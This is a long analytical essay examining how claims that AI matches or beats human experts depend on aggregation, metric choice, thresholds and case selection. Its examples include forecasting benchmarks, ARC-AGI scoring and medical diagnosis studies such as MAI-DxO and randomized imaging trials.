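A third objection is to the institute's view that market questions are a better test of judgment. Its examples of these questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can estimate from climate data. If many market questions are like that, AI could lead on them without being good at the unusual political questions that Good Judgment's clients ask. Neither side has published a breakdown showing how many market questions are of this kind.

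The company's most serious charge is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows contestants the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

As evidence that superforecasters do more than that, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of US interest rate forecasts, in which an AI system only matched the market. It adds that superforecasters were certain of the September 2025 rate cut when the market's probability was in the low 90s. The rate cut example is weak evidence, because the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year and Good Judgment picked this one after knowing the result.

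### Does anyone beat the market price?

Dominus tested the copying question on 423,396 forecasts that had resolved by August 11, 2026. The analysis compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. After a correction that limits false discoveries to about 5% of all discoveries, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

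Two forecasters would count as beating the market without the correction for running 527 tests. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters had −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016).

Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi's system because other people had already named both in July. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but much less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it topped the market rankings. The August test reused forecasts that had put it there, so the selection and the test were not independent.

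The contestants also faced a harder benchmark than the headline result suggests. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the price on the due date, about ten days later, which reflected more information. Copying the older price would have scored 0.0076 worse on average than copying the newer one, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they saw. On the public leaderboard, 88% of entries did no better than the newer price, and 75% did no better than the older one.

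Most systems would have scored better by submitting the market price unchanged. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their written reasoning, so the AI had no advantage in that respect.

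A system that only copied the market price could at best match the market. If Cassi's lead over the market is real, it must be adding something to the price, though that could be information from other markets rather than its own judgment.

### Whether the question mix explains the result

Dominus also checked the assumption behind the difficulty adjustment. The superforecasters' market score is based on 57 resolved questions, while some AI entries had answered up to 3,076 other questions. The adjustment would be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some kinds of question and one side had more of those.

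The average forecasting entry did best relative to the market when the market price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The gap between its best and worst relative results was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, the gap was only 0.013.

Yet this mattered very little for the human score. The superforecasters had more questions in the middle of the range and fewer near the extremes, and the effects nearly canceled out. Reweighting their questions to match the full pool would change their adjusted score by 0.0006, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, which is small even compared with Cassi's 0.0047 lead over them. This check covers only how certain the market was, but a difference in topics, or in how predictable the world was in 2024 and 2026, could still favor one side.

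Noise is a much bigger problem than the question mix. The two intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions, so Cassi's system could plausibly be from 0.020 worse to 0.029 better. A deficit of 0.020 is as large as the overall gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, and nobody described that gap as parity.

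### New forecasts from both sides

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would allow a paired comparison with current AI systems for the first time since 2024. No results appear to have been published by early December. Alexander still relied on the July report in his November 19 essay.

For now, the best evidence from questions that both AI and experts answered comes from Metaculus's matches between bots and professional forecasters. Wilson lists the bot team's average scores as −11.3 and −8.9 in the second half of 2024 and −17.7 and −20.0 in the first half of 2025. The matches in spring and summer 2026 were near-ties. The humans are Metaculus's professionals, not the superforecasters of 2024, and the questions are mostly short-term. But the matches need no difficulty adjustment or old human baseline, and they also show AI drawing roughly level with expert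 forecasters in 2026.

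## Comparing a group's answer with an individual's

In Metaculus's matches, both sides are teams, and Metaculus combines each team's forecasts. Many other comparisons combine answers on only one side, which alone can decide who wins. Suppose five experts each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote would be right on 94% of questions. An AI with 88% accuracy would beat each expert by eight percentage points but lose to their vote by six.

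Voting helps less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes, and it lowers accuracy when each expert is wrong more often than right. Five people who are each right 40% of the time are right only 32% of the time by majority vote.

### How much averaging reduces error

With probabilities, the usual method is to take an average or a median. Suppose *n* forecasters are unbiased and equally good. Each has error variance *v*, the average squared distance between their forecast and the best possible one, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv*, then divides by *n*²:

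[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = *v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

An error variance of 0.04 means that forecasts typically miss by 20 percentage points. Averaging then gives these variances:

| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove the mistakes forecasters share. If each forecaster's error has variance *v* and any two errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average error can't fall below *rv*, however many forecasters there are. At a correlation of 0.4, averaging ten forecasters reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

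An unbiased forecaster's expected Brier score is their error variance plus an unavoidable amount, since even the best possible forecast is rarely 0% or 100%. Averaging ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.4 therefore improves the Brier score by 0.022, slightly more than the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

Averaging can help biased forecasters too. If two people give an event probabilities of 60% and 90% and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625. The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of its members' scores, and it is better whenever they disagree. It can still be worse than the best member's score, as here.

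### Human panels that score 100%

A more lenient way to combine answers is to count a question as solved if a few members of a group solve it. This is how humans are scored on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private puzzles and together solved 100%.

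The difference between a person and a panel is much larger on the second version. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, had between two and ten people attempt each task and kept only evaluation tasks that at least two of them solved, so the panel's score is 100% by construction. Individual attempts succeeded 75% of the time when the researchers aggregated the results by task, and 66% when they counted every test grid. They treated any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so some of the failures may come from people who barely tried.

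The rule is easier to satisfy with more testers. If everyone has a 50% chance of solving a task, two people will both solve it 25% of the time, while at least two out of ten will solve it 99% of the time.

Pooling results raises AI scores too. In a 2020 competition on the first version, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, counting a puzzle as solved if any team solved it. That 49% is the closest AI counterpart to the human panel's 100%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on the second version by itself, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This is below the panel's score but well above the success rate of individual human attempts.

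The third version of ARC-AGI consists of small games without instructions. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation summarizes this as humans being able to solve 100% of the games. That figure could hold even if the average person finished only a fifth of the games, though in practice six or more people solved many of them.

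The benchmark scores AI systems differently, based on how many actions they take. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't count. The benchmark squares the ratio of the baseline to the AI's number of actions, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level.

Few people would score 100% under this rule. A player who finishes every level with 20% more actions than the baseline gets 69%, and one who finishes only four of five levels gets at most 67%. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Even the lower score could be better than a typical tester's.

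*H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on the first version of the ARC benchmark, reports the average score separately from the share of tasks that at least one participant solved. It also gives low and high estimates of the average to account for people who dropped out.

### One model against a superforecaster median

A reader raised the same mismatch with the Forecasting Research Institute, objecting that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. The reader proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

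By the formula, if individual superforecasters typically missed by 20 points and their errors had a correlation of 0.4, combining the eight or so forecasts on each question would improve the Brier score by 0.021, enough to explain the entire gap to GPT-4.5. If they typically missed by 10 points, combining would explain about a quarter of the gap. The correlation may also have been higher than 0.4, because the superforecasters shared their forecasts partway through, and that would make the improvement smaller.

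It would be hard to tell from the 2024 data whether the best model was better than the best individual superforecaster, because each person answered so few questions alone that luck would account for much of the highest score.

One reply to the objection is that the leading AI entries are groups too. ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard lets entrants combine models, and *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi's system as an ensemble whose reasoning another model analyzes to produce the final forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from the investment firm Bridgewater, in which a supervisor model reconciles several forecasts before a statistical calibration step. With entries like these, both sides are groups, and the AI side may combine its forecasts with a more sophisticated method than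 a median. The objection still applies to a single model that answers once.

Another reply is that the group is sometimes the right standard. A government office that already pays for a superforecaster team's median needs to know whether an AI would beat that median. An office that would otherwise ask one analyst should compare the AI with analysts working alone.

People disagree about which standard the word "superhuman" implies. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* proposed that a superhuman AI should consistently beat the crowd on a large random sample of questions from a good forecasting site. A commenter objected that this bar is unfairly high because crowds are already superhuman. FutureSearch answered that a few people do about as well as the crowd, and that the papers it criticized had claimed to match or beat crowds.

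Metaculus's community forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Very few people beat it. Some of its strength comes from being up to date, which is less impressive for an AI to match.

The choice of group also matters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best ones apparently beat the general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Good Judgment complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, and cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals. Discussion can improve each person's forecast, but it also makes their errors more alike, so taking the median helps less.

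### Teams of 1 to 274 bots

Forecasters can do much worse than their opponents individually and still score nearly as well as a team. In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, nine of the ten professionals scored more points than any bot. Yet the ten-bot team finished only 1.25 points per question behind the professionals' team, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

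Aggregation helped the bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The differences among these bot teams could easily be due to chance.

The professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question, which probably reduced their gain from aggregation and may also have improved their individual scores. The individual ranking therefore compared bots working alone with people who could consult one another.

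Many of the bots also combined several forecasts into one, though. Each of Metaculus's own bots forecast every question five times and submitted a combined answer. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, used the median of several models' forecasts, including Grok's because its errors were less correlated with the others'.

The individual ranking was also based on total points. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions, so it came 15th even though its average score was higher than those of six professionals.

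In spring, the team performed worse as it grew beyond about ten bots, until performance leveled off at around 50 bots. Wilson's summer scores fit the same pattern, with −0.26 for the ten-bot team and −12.08 for all 274 bots.

The averaging formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, and these bots weren't. Averaging a forecaster with a worse one whose errors are independent helps only if the worse one's error variance is less than three times the better one's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the limit is about 1.9 times. Taking the median limits the damage from a few terrible forecasts, but not when weak bots make up most of the team.

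Choosing the best team size after seeing the scores is also post hoc selection. Metaculus tried nearly 30 sizes in spring, and the four-bot team scored highest. Metaculus used the ten-bot team for its main result, rather than reporting only the four-bot team as "the AI", and chose its members by their performance on other questions.

### Crowds of language models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of an AI crowd. The researchers asked twelve language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament held from October 2023 to January 2024. They queried each model three times per question and compared the models' median with the median from the tournament's 925 human participants. The model crowd did significantly better than answering 50% to every question, which GPT-4 alone had not done in an earlier study.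 The model crowd's accuracy wasn't significantly different from the human crowd's.

That was the preregistered result. In an exploratory analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues also found the two crowds equivalent, but FutureSearch pointed out that their limits for equivalence allowed a difference of 0.081 in Brier score. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so someone who answered 50% to every question, which gives a score of 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent to it. With only 31 questions, the study couldn't have supported a much stricter test.

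The models also shared a bias toward yes. Their average forecast was significantly above 50%, although the questions resolved yes and no almost equally often. Taking a median doesn't remove an error that most members share. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, the models became 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

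Averaging forecasts from newer models can also give poor results. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to forecast without searching the internet. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Douven then used 160 older questions to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns how much weight to give each forecaster. It scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions. The weights depended more on how unusual a model's errors were than on its accuracy, and nine of the 15 models got negative weights. This suggests that the regression was using differences between the models, not just picking the best ones.

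But some of the improvement may have come from making less extreme forecasts. Douven found that a formula based only on the difference between two models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.243, almost as good as the regression's. That formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the confident mistakes that the Brier score penalizes most.

### Recalibrating only the AI's forecasts

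Processing one side's answers can change a result even when both sides are groups. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that the bot was superhuman because it did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, which are mostly superhuman themselves.

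On 177 past Metaculus questions, the bot's raw Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. After recalibration, the bot scored 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd, whose forecasts were not recalibrated.

The method was Platt scaling, which replaces each forecast *p* with a new forecast *q*:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The values of *a* and *b* come from questions with known outcomes. A positive *a* raises every forecast, and a *b* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

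Crowd forecasts can benefit from this processing too. When people have different pieces of evidence, their average forecast tends to be too close to 50%, because nobody's forecast reflects all the evidence. FutureSearch suggested asking whether the AI would still win if the crowd's forecasts were processed the same way. It disclosed that it sells AI forecasting and so competes with simple bots like this one. The crowd needed to improve by only 0.0018 to match the AI, a little over a quarter of what the bot had gained.

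Recalibration can be a legitimate part of an AI system if its developers fit it on separate questions. Someone choosing between the finished bot and the published Metaculus forecast should compare the two as they are. A claim that the bot has better judgment than the crowd requires processing both forecasts the same way.

According to a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the bot did worse than the crowd when the researcher Danny Halawi ran the same code on 324 new questions. Its Brier score was 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd, a gap about eight times the gain from recalibration. Leakage may have inflated the original result. Another commenter searched for news on one of the example questions, whether Israel would attack Iran, and found that an article dated August 2022 contained updates from April 2024.

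### Choosing weights and metrics after the results

The FiveThirtyNine announcement reported accuracy instead of Brier scores, with 87.7% for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. The bot's margin of error was 1.4 points, twice its lead. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, regardless of how confident each forecast was. The crowd had better raw Brier scores than the bot.

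Douven's results show how many such choices there can be. The logistic regression had a better Brier score than a neural network trained on the same questions (0.241 against 0.264), but the network was right more often (61% against 57%). Even the choice between simple averages can reverse a result. The ten large commercial models beat the five small ones by 8.9% with the ordinary average, but the small models did better by 2.7% with the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low probabilities.

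Composite scores also depend on the choice of weights. ARC-AGI-3 squares each level's efficiency and gives later levels more weight. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. Suppose player A finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions, and player B matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck.

| Scoring rule | Player A | Player B |
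|---|---|---|
| Squared efficiency, later levels count more (the actual rule) | 25% | 40% |
| Plain efficiency, later levels count more | 50% | 40% |
| Plain efficiency, equal weights | 50% | 60% |
| Share of levels finished | 100% | 60% |

Each rule is defensible, and the winner changes from one row to the next. If A were a person and B an AI, someone who had seen both games could make either one look better by choosing the rule. The foundation published its rule and its reasons in spring 2026, months before the current leading models took the test, so nobody could have tailored the rule to their results.

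If each side leads on one component of a score, the choice of weights can make either side win. An AI that leads by four points on dataset questions and trails by two on market questions wins overall if dataset questions get more than a third of the weight.

Choosing the most favorable of several measures also creates a winner's curse. If an AI and a group of experts are equally good and five independent measures are equally noisy, the AI will appear ahead by an average of 1.16 standard errors on the measure that favors it most. Real measures of the same forecasts are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

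Some changes to the scoring are justified even after a contest has started. Metaculus found that bots could inflate their scores on certain numeric questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which is hard for people to do by clicking on the website, so it converted those questions to a format that removed the advantage. The change helped the humans, but it would have been equally justified if they had been winning.

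## Thresholds, outcomes and cases chosen after the results in medicine

An AI system that reads medical images usually gives each patient a score, such as 0.83 for suspected cancer. Its developers have to choose a threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the test finds, but reduces specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears.

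A radiologist who gives a yes or no for each scan has one sensitivity and one specificity. The AI has a different pair for each threshold, and a developer who has already seen the doctors' results can pick the threshold at which the AI compares best with the doctors.

### Matching the doctors' specificity

Researchers can compare an AI with doctors by setting the AI's threshold so that its specificity matches the doctors', then comparing their sensitivity. If the developers choose that threshold on the test cases, the comparison favors the AI.

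Suppose the AI and the doctors are equally good, and at 90% specificity each would find 75% of sick patients in the long run. In the test, the doctors clear 18 of the 20 healthy patients. To find as many sick patients as possible, the developers choose the lowest threshold at which the AI also clears 18, which is just above the 18th-lowest of the 20 healthy patients' scores. A new healthy patient's score is equally likely to land in any of the 21 gaps around those 20 scores, and 18 of the gaps are below the threshold. The AI would therefore clear only 18/21, or 86%, of new healthy patients. The threshold is too low, so the AI finds more sick patients than it would at a true specificity of 90%.

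If the scores of healthy and sick patients each follow a bell curve, the average results are:

| | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90% | 75% |
| AI, threshold chosen on the test cases | 90% | 78% |
| AI, same threshold, new patients | 86% | 78% |
| AI, threshold set on thousands of separate patients | 90% | 75% |

The AI's three-point lead in the second row is false. It comes from lower specificity, which becomes apparent when the AI is tested on new patients. Setting the threshold on a large, separate group of patients eliminates the lead.

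This bias shrinks quickly as the test grows, to less than a percentage point with 200 healthy patients. Small tests allow larger biases. With 20 sick patients, the standard error of the sensitivity is about 10 points, and developers can exploit that chance variation by matching a different doctor, or by matching sensitivity and comparing specificity. Fixing the threshold before the test also rules out these choices.

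Averaging the results of doctors who use different thresholds can also make an AI look better than doctors it only matches. Suppose one doctor clears 95% of healthy patients and finds 62% of sick ones, while another clears 80% and finds 87%. The AI would match either doctor's results at the right threshold. The doctors average 87.5% specificity and 74.5% sensitivity. At 87.5% specificity the AI finds 79% of sick patients, so it appears to beat the average doctor by 4.5 points. This happens because each further point of specificity lowers sensitivity by more than the last, and testing more patients doesn't reduce the error. Researchers can avoid it by comparing the AI with each doctor at that doctor's own specificity and then averaging the differences.

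### Imaging reviews from 2019 and 2020

Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, reviewed 82 studies of AI systems that classify medical images. Only 25 of the studies tested the AI on images from outside the population used to develop it, and 14 of those tested the AI and the professionals on the same sample. In these 14, the AI and the professionals performed nearly equally well, with sensitivities of 87.0% and 86.4% and specificities of 92.5% and 90.5%, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

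A study could contribute several results, for instance from different algorithms. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues used the most accurate result from each study, which is a form of post hoc selection. This choice probably raised the scores, and it helped whichever side had more results to choose from. If that was usually the AI, its small lead is even weaker evidence that it is better.

Radiology Business quotes the team's finding that tests on internal data overestimated accuracy for both AI and professionals. The professionals had not been trained on those data, so overfitting can't explain their drop on outside images. The outside cases were probably harder, which may also explain part of the AI's drop. The professionals were also at a disadvantage, because only four studies gave them the additional clinical information they would normally have, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Lancet*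 (2019).

A year later, *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined the design and claims of 81 imaging studies. The median test set had 337 cases, and the median comparison group had four experts. With the median share of positive cases, 44%, a sensitivity of 87% would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points. A typical study therefore couldn't reliably detect a lead of a few points. Choosing the threshold on a test set of that size would have added less than a point, so sampling noise was the larger problem. Only 14 of the 81 studies reported calculating how many cases they needed.

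The abstracts were much more confident than these numbers justify. In 61 of the 81, the researchers described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians, and in 23 they called it superior. None of those 23 abstracts mentioned a need for prospective trials, which recruit patients first and collect the results afterward. One team that had only analyzed old records included in its abstract a web address where patients could upload their own eye scans. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of faults in the analysis, such as too few participants or no allowance for overfitting. They also searched the trial registries and found just ten randomized trials of deep learning in medical imaging, two with published results.

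Comparison groups may have grown since then. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer research, gives an average of 12 clinicians per AI model. But one study supplied 109 of the 499 clinicians, and without it the average is about ten. The median would be the fair comparison with the earlier review, and it could be lower still.

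### Can a medical AI competition crown a lucky winner?

Organizers of medical AI competitions score every team's system on hidden images. When each team may submit only one or two systems, no team can gradually tune its system to those images. Skeptics reply that the winner's curse still applies, because the organizers pick the best of hundreds of teams.

The top teams in a competition can be separated by tiny margins. In 2019, 351 teams competed to outline collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well a system's outline overlapped with the correct one, and the top two teams were 0.0014 apart on at most about 3,200 images. If this were a difference between two accuracies of around 87%, measured on separate groups of patients, each group would need roughly 900,000 patients to give an 80% chance of detecting it.

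That figure is too high, since both systems read the same images, and a paired comparison needs far fewer of them. If one system was right and the other wrong on 2% of the images, about 80,000 would be enough. That is still 25 times as many as the competition had, so the skeptics are right that such a contest can't show which of the top two systems is better.

A better defense of competitions is that it hardly matters whether the first-placed system is better than the second. A hospital could do well with any of the leading systems, and other researchers can reuse the data and methods. The winner's score may also be fairly accurate. Even if all 351 teams had been equally good, the best score on 3,200 images would overstate the winner's true accuracy by less than two percentage points, according to the expected-maximum formula.

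This defense is weaker for small tests. MURA, a competition on X-rays of bones and joints, had 70 teams but only 207 test cases. If the systems were equally good and about 85% accurate, the winner's score could be about six points too high, enough to produce a false lead over radiologists. In a competition of any size, the hidden images may also come from the same hospitals as the training images, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how the system would do elsewhere.

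### Language models against junior and senior clinicians

A language model that names a disease in words has no threshold to adjust, but researchers still choose the cases and the clinicians. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, combined 83 studies published up to June 2024, of which 17 included physicians. The models were 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts (95% interval 4.4 to 27.1). They were within one point of non-experts, give or take about 15 points. Whether AI appeared to match "physicians" therefore depended heavily on which physicians a study recruited. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the size of the gap is out of date.

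Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because their test sets were small or the models' training data was unknown. Risk of bias made no significant difference to the results (p = 0.92), but this is weak evidence that it didn't matter, because only six of the 17 studies with physicians were at low risk. Small test sets also make results noisier without favoring either side, so their effects could cancel out across studies. There was also some evidence of publication bias, so the published studies may not be typical of all those carried out.

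A more recent review shows that the method of combining studies can change whether AI or experts appear more accurate. *Meta-Analysis on Comparison of Diagnostic Accuracy Between Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare Professionals* (2026) covers 32 studies and mixes language models with image classifiers and symptom checkers. AI was significantly more accurate than general clinicians and trainees. In the comparison with experts, AI averaged 91% accuracy and the experts 86%, which would make AI's odds of a correct diagnosis 1.65 times theirs. But the pooled odds ratio, which gives more weight to more precise studies, was 0.72, in favor of the experts. Its interval ran from 0.25 to 2.07, so the evidence doesn't establish which was more accurate.

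The largest review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Language models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons. The other 67% may include ties as well as human wins. The outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

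At least a quarter of these studies had a sample size below 30. With 30 cases and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a simple count of wins will include many due to luck. Fewer than a quarter of the studies used real patient data. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a separate review of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which only 5% used real patient data and nearly half used exam-style questions.

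### MAI-DxO and the journal's hardest cases

Microsoft reported an unusually large lead over physicians for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of up to 85.5% for the system on difficult cases, compared with about 20% for physicians.

The cases come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as puzzles that generally end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025, so they didn't pick the ones that suited their system, but the journal had already chosen them for their difficulty and teaching value.

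Each case became a dialogue. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers, and makes up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another model grades the final diagnosis.

MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next. One of them keeps a list of likely diseases, for example, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. Nori and colleagues tested five configurations, ranging from an immediate guess to an ensemble of several panels, and they also tested 15 language models without the panel. The main results were:

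| Entrant | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, average | 56 held-out cases | 19.9% |
| Best physician | 56 held-out cases | 41% |
| GPT-4o alone | All 304 | 49.3% |
| o3 alone | All 304 | 78.6% |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | All 304 | 81.9% |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | All 304 | 85.5% |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 56 held-out cases | 83.9% |

The headline compares the AI's and physicians' scores on different sets of cases. The AI scored 85.5% on all 304 cases, including 248 that the team had access to during development. The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, and each completed 36 of them on average. The team had kept these 56 hidden from itself until its methods were final.

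MAI-DxO still led without this mismatch, scoring 83.9% on the 56 held-out cases, 64 points above the average physician. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so leakage is an unlikely explanation for the lead. Picking the best configuration can't explain it either, because the best of five equally good configurations would score only about two points too high on 304 cases. Even the best physician, identified after the results, was less than half as accurate as MAI-DxO.

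The physicians' working conditions are a more serious problem. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the team wanted to measure what the physicians could do by themselves. A search could also have turned up the answers to the published cases, and some search engines show AI-written summaries. These are good reasons, but doctors at work can look things up and consult colleagues, as the team acknowledges. The ban also puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because a language model has learned from far more medical text than a person can remember.

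The choice of physicians also favored the AI. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Such doctors would normally refer many patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases span many fields, and argue that no single doctor could master them all. They leave open whether the AI should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team. The answer depends on whom the patient would otherwise see.

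The physicians may also have hurried. They spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the team had asked them to complete as many as they could during the study.

Grading by a language model seems to have introduced few errors. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half of them from MAI-DxO, and disagreed with the model's grades on five. They thought four of those five grades were too strict.

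No patient in the benchmark was healthy or had only a harmless complaint, so nobody could measure false alarms. An AI that suspected a rare disease in everyone might do well on these cases and still send many healthy people for needless tests. The results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than generalists working from memory at solving published puzzles, but much weaker evidence about ordinary practice. Nori and colleagues call for testing it in everyday clinics.

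Other studies suggest that AI's advantage extends beyond rare diseases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, five language models each had a better than 90% chance of a high rating on all 11 criteria. The clinicians' chance was below 50% on several criteria, and only 11% on the criterion of whether they had left out critical information. That criterion may favor long answers, which take a language model little time to write. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that a language model also outperformed physicians on real emergency-room data, and presents this as a reason to begin clinical testing.

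### Trials that fix the outcome first

Researchers running a randomized trial can register the primary outcome and the number of patients before they see any results. Nagendran and colleagues describe a Chinese trial, published in 2019, of an AI system for children with cataracts. Its registration named accuracy for congenital cataracts as the primary outcome and planned for 350 patients, which is the number the trial enrolled. The AI's diagnoses were right 87% of the time, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

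The same AI had scored 98% in an earlier test that was not randomized. Compared with the consultants' 99%, that score would have made the AI look about as good as they were. The patients in the two tests may have differed, so selection may not explain the whole drop, but the earlier score clearly overstated how well the AI would perform in these clinics.

Two other outcomes favored the AI. It reached a diagnosis in 2.8 minutes, while the consultants took 8.5, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it. Speed and satisfaction matter to a clinic, but they don't make up for a wrong diagnosis. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented the trial as a win for AI.

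The consultants' 12-point lead over the AI in this trial is far smaller than MAI-DxO's 64-point lead over generalists, but it supports a firmer conclusion about practice because the AI was tested on real patients in working clinics and compared with senior specialists, and the choice of main outcome was public beforehand. The conclusion applies only to that system, which is several generations old.

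Many trials test whether doctors do better with AI than without it. In a colonoscopy trial with 1,058 patients, doctors who received AI alerts found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors without alerts. The adenoma detection rate was a registered outcome, so this is good evidence that the alerts helped. No arm of the trial used the AI alone, so the trial didn't test whether AI beats doctors.

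Designs without a separate control group are less convincing. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then, on the same day, diagnosed them again with a language model's help. Some of any improvement could come from seeing the cases a second time.

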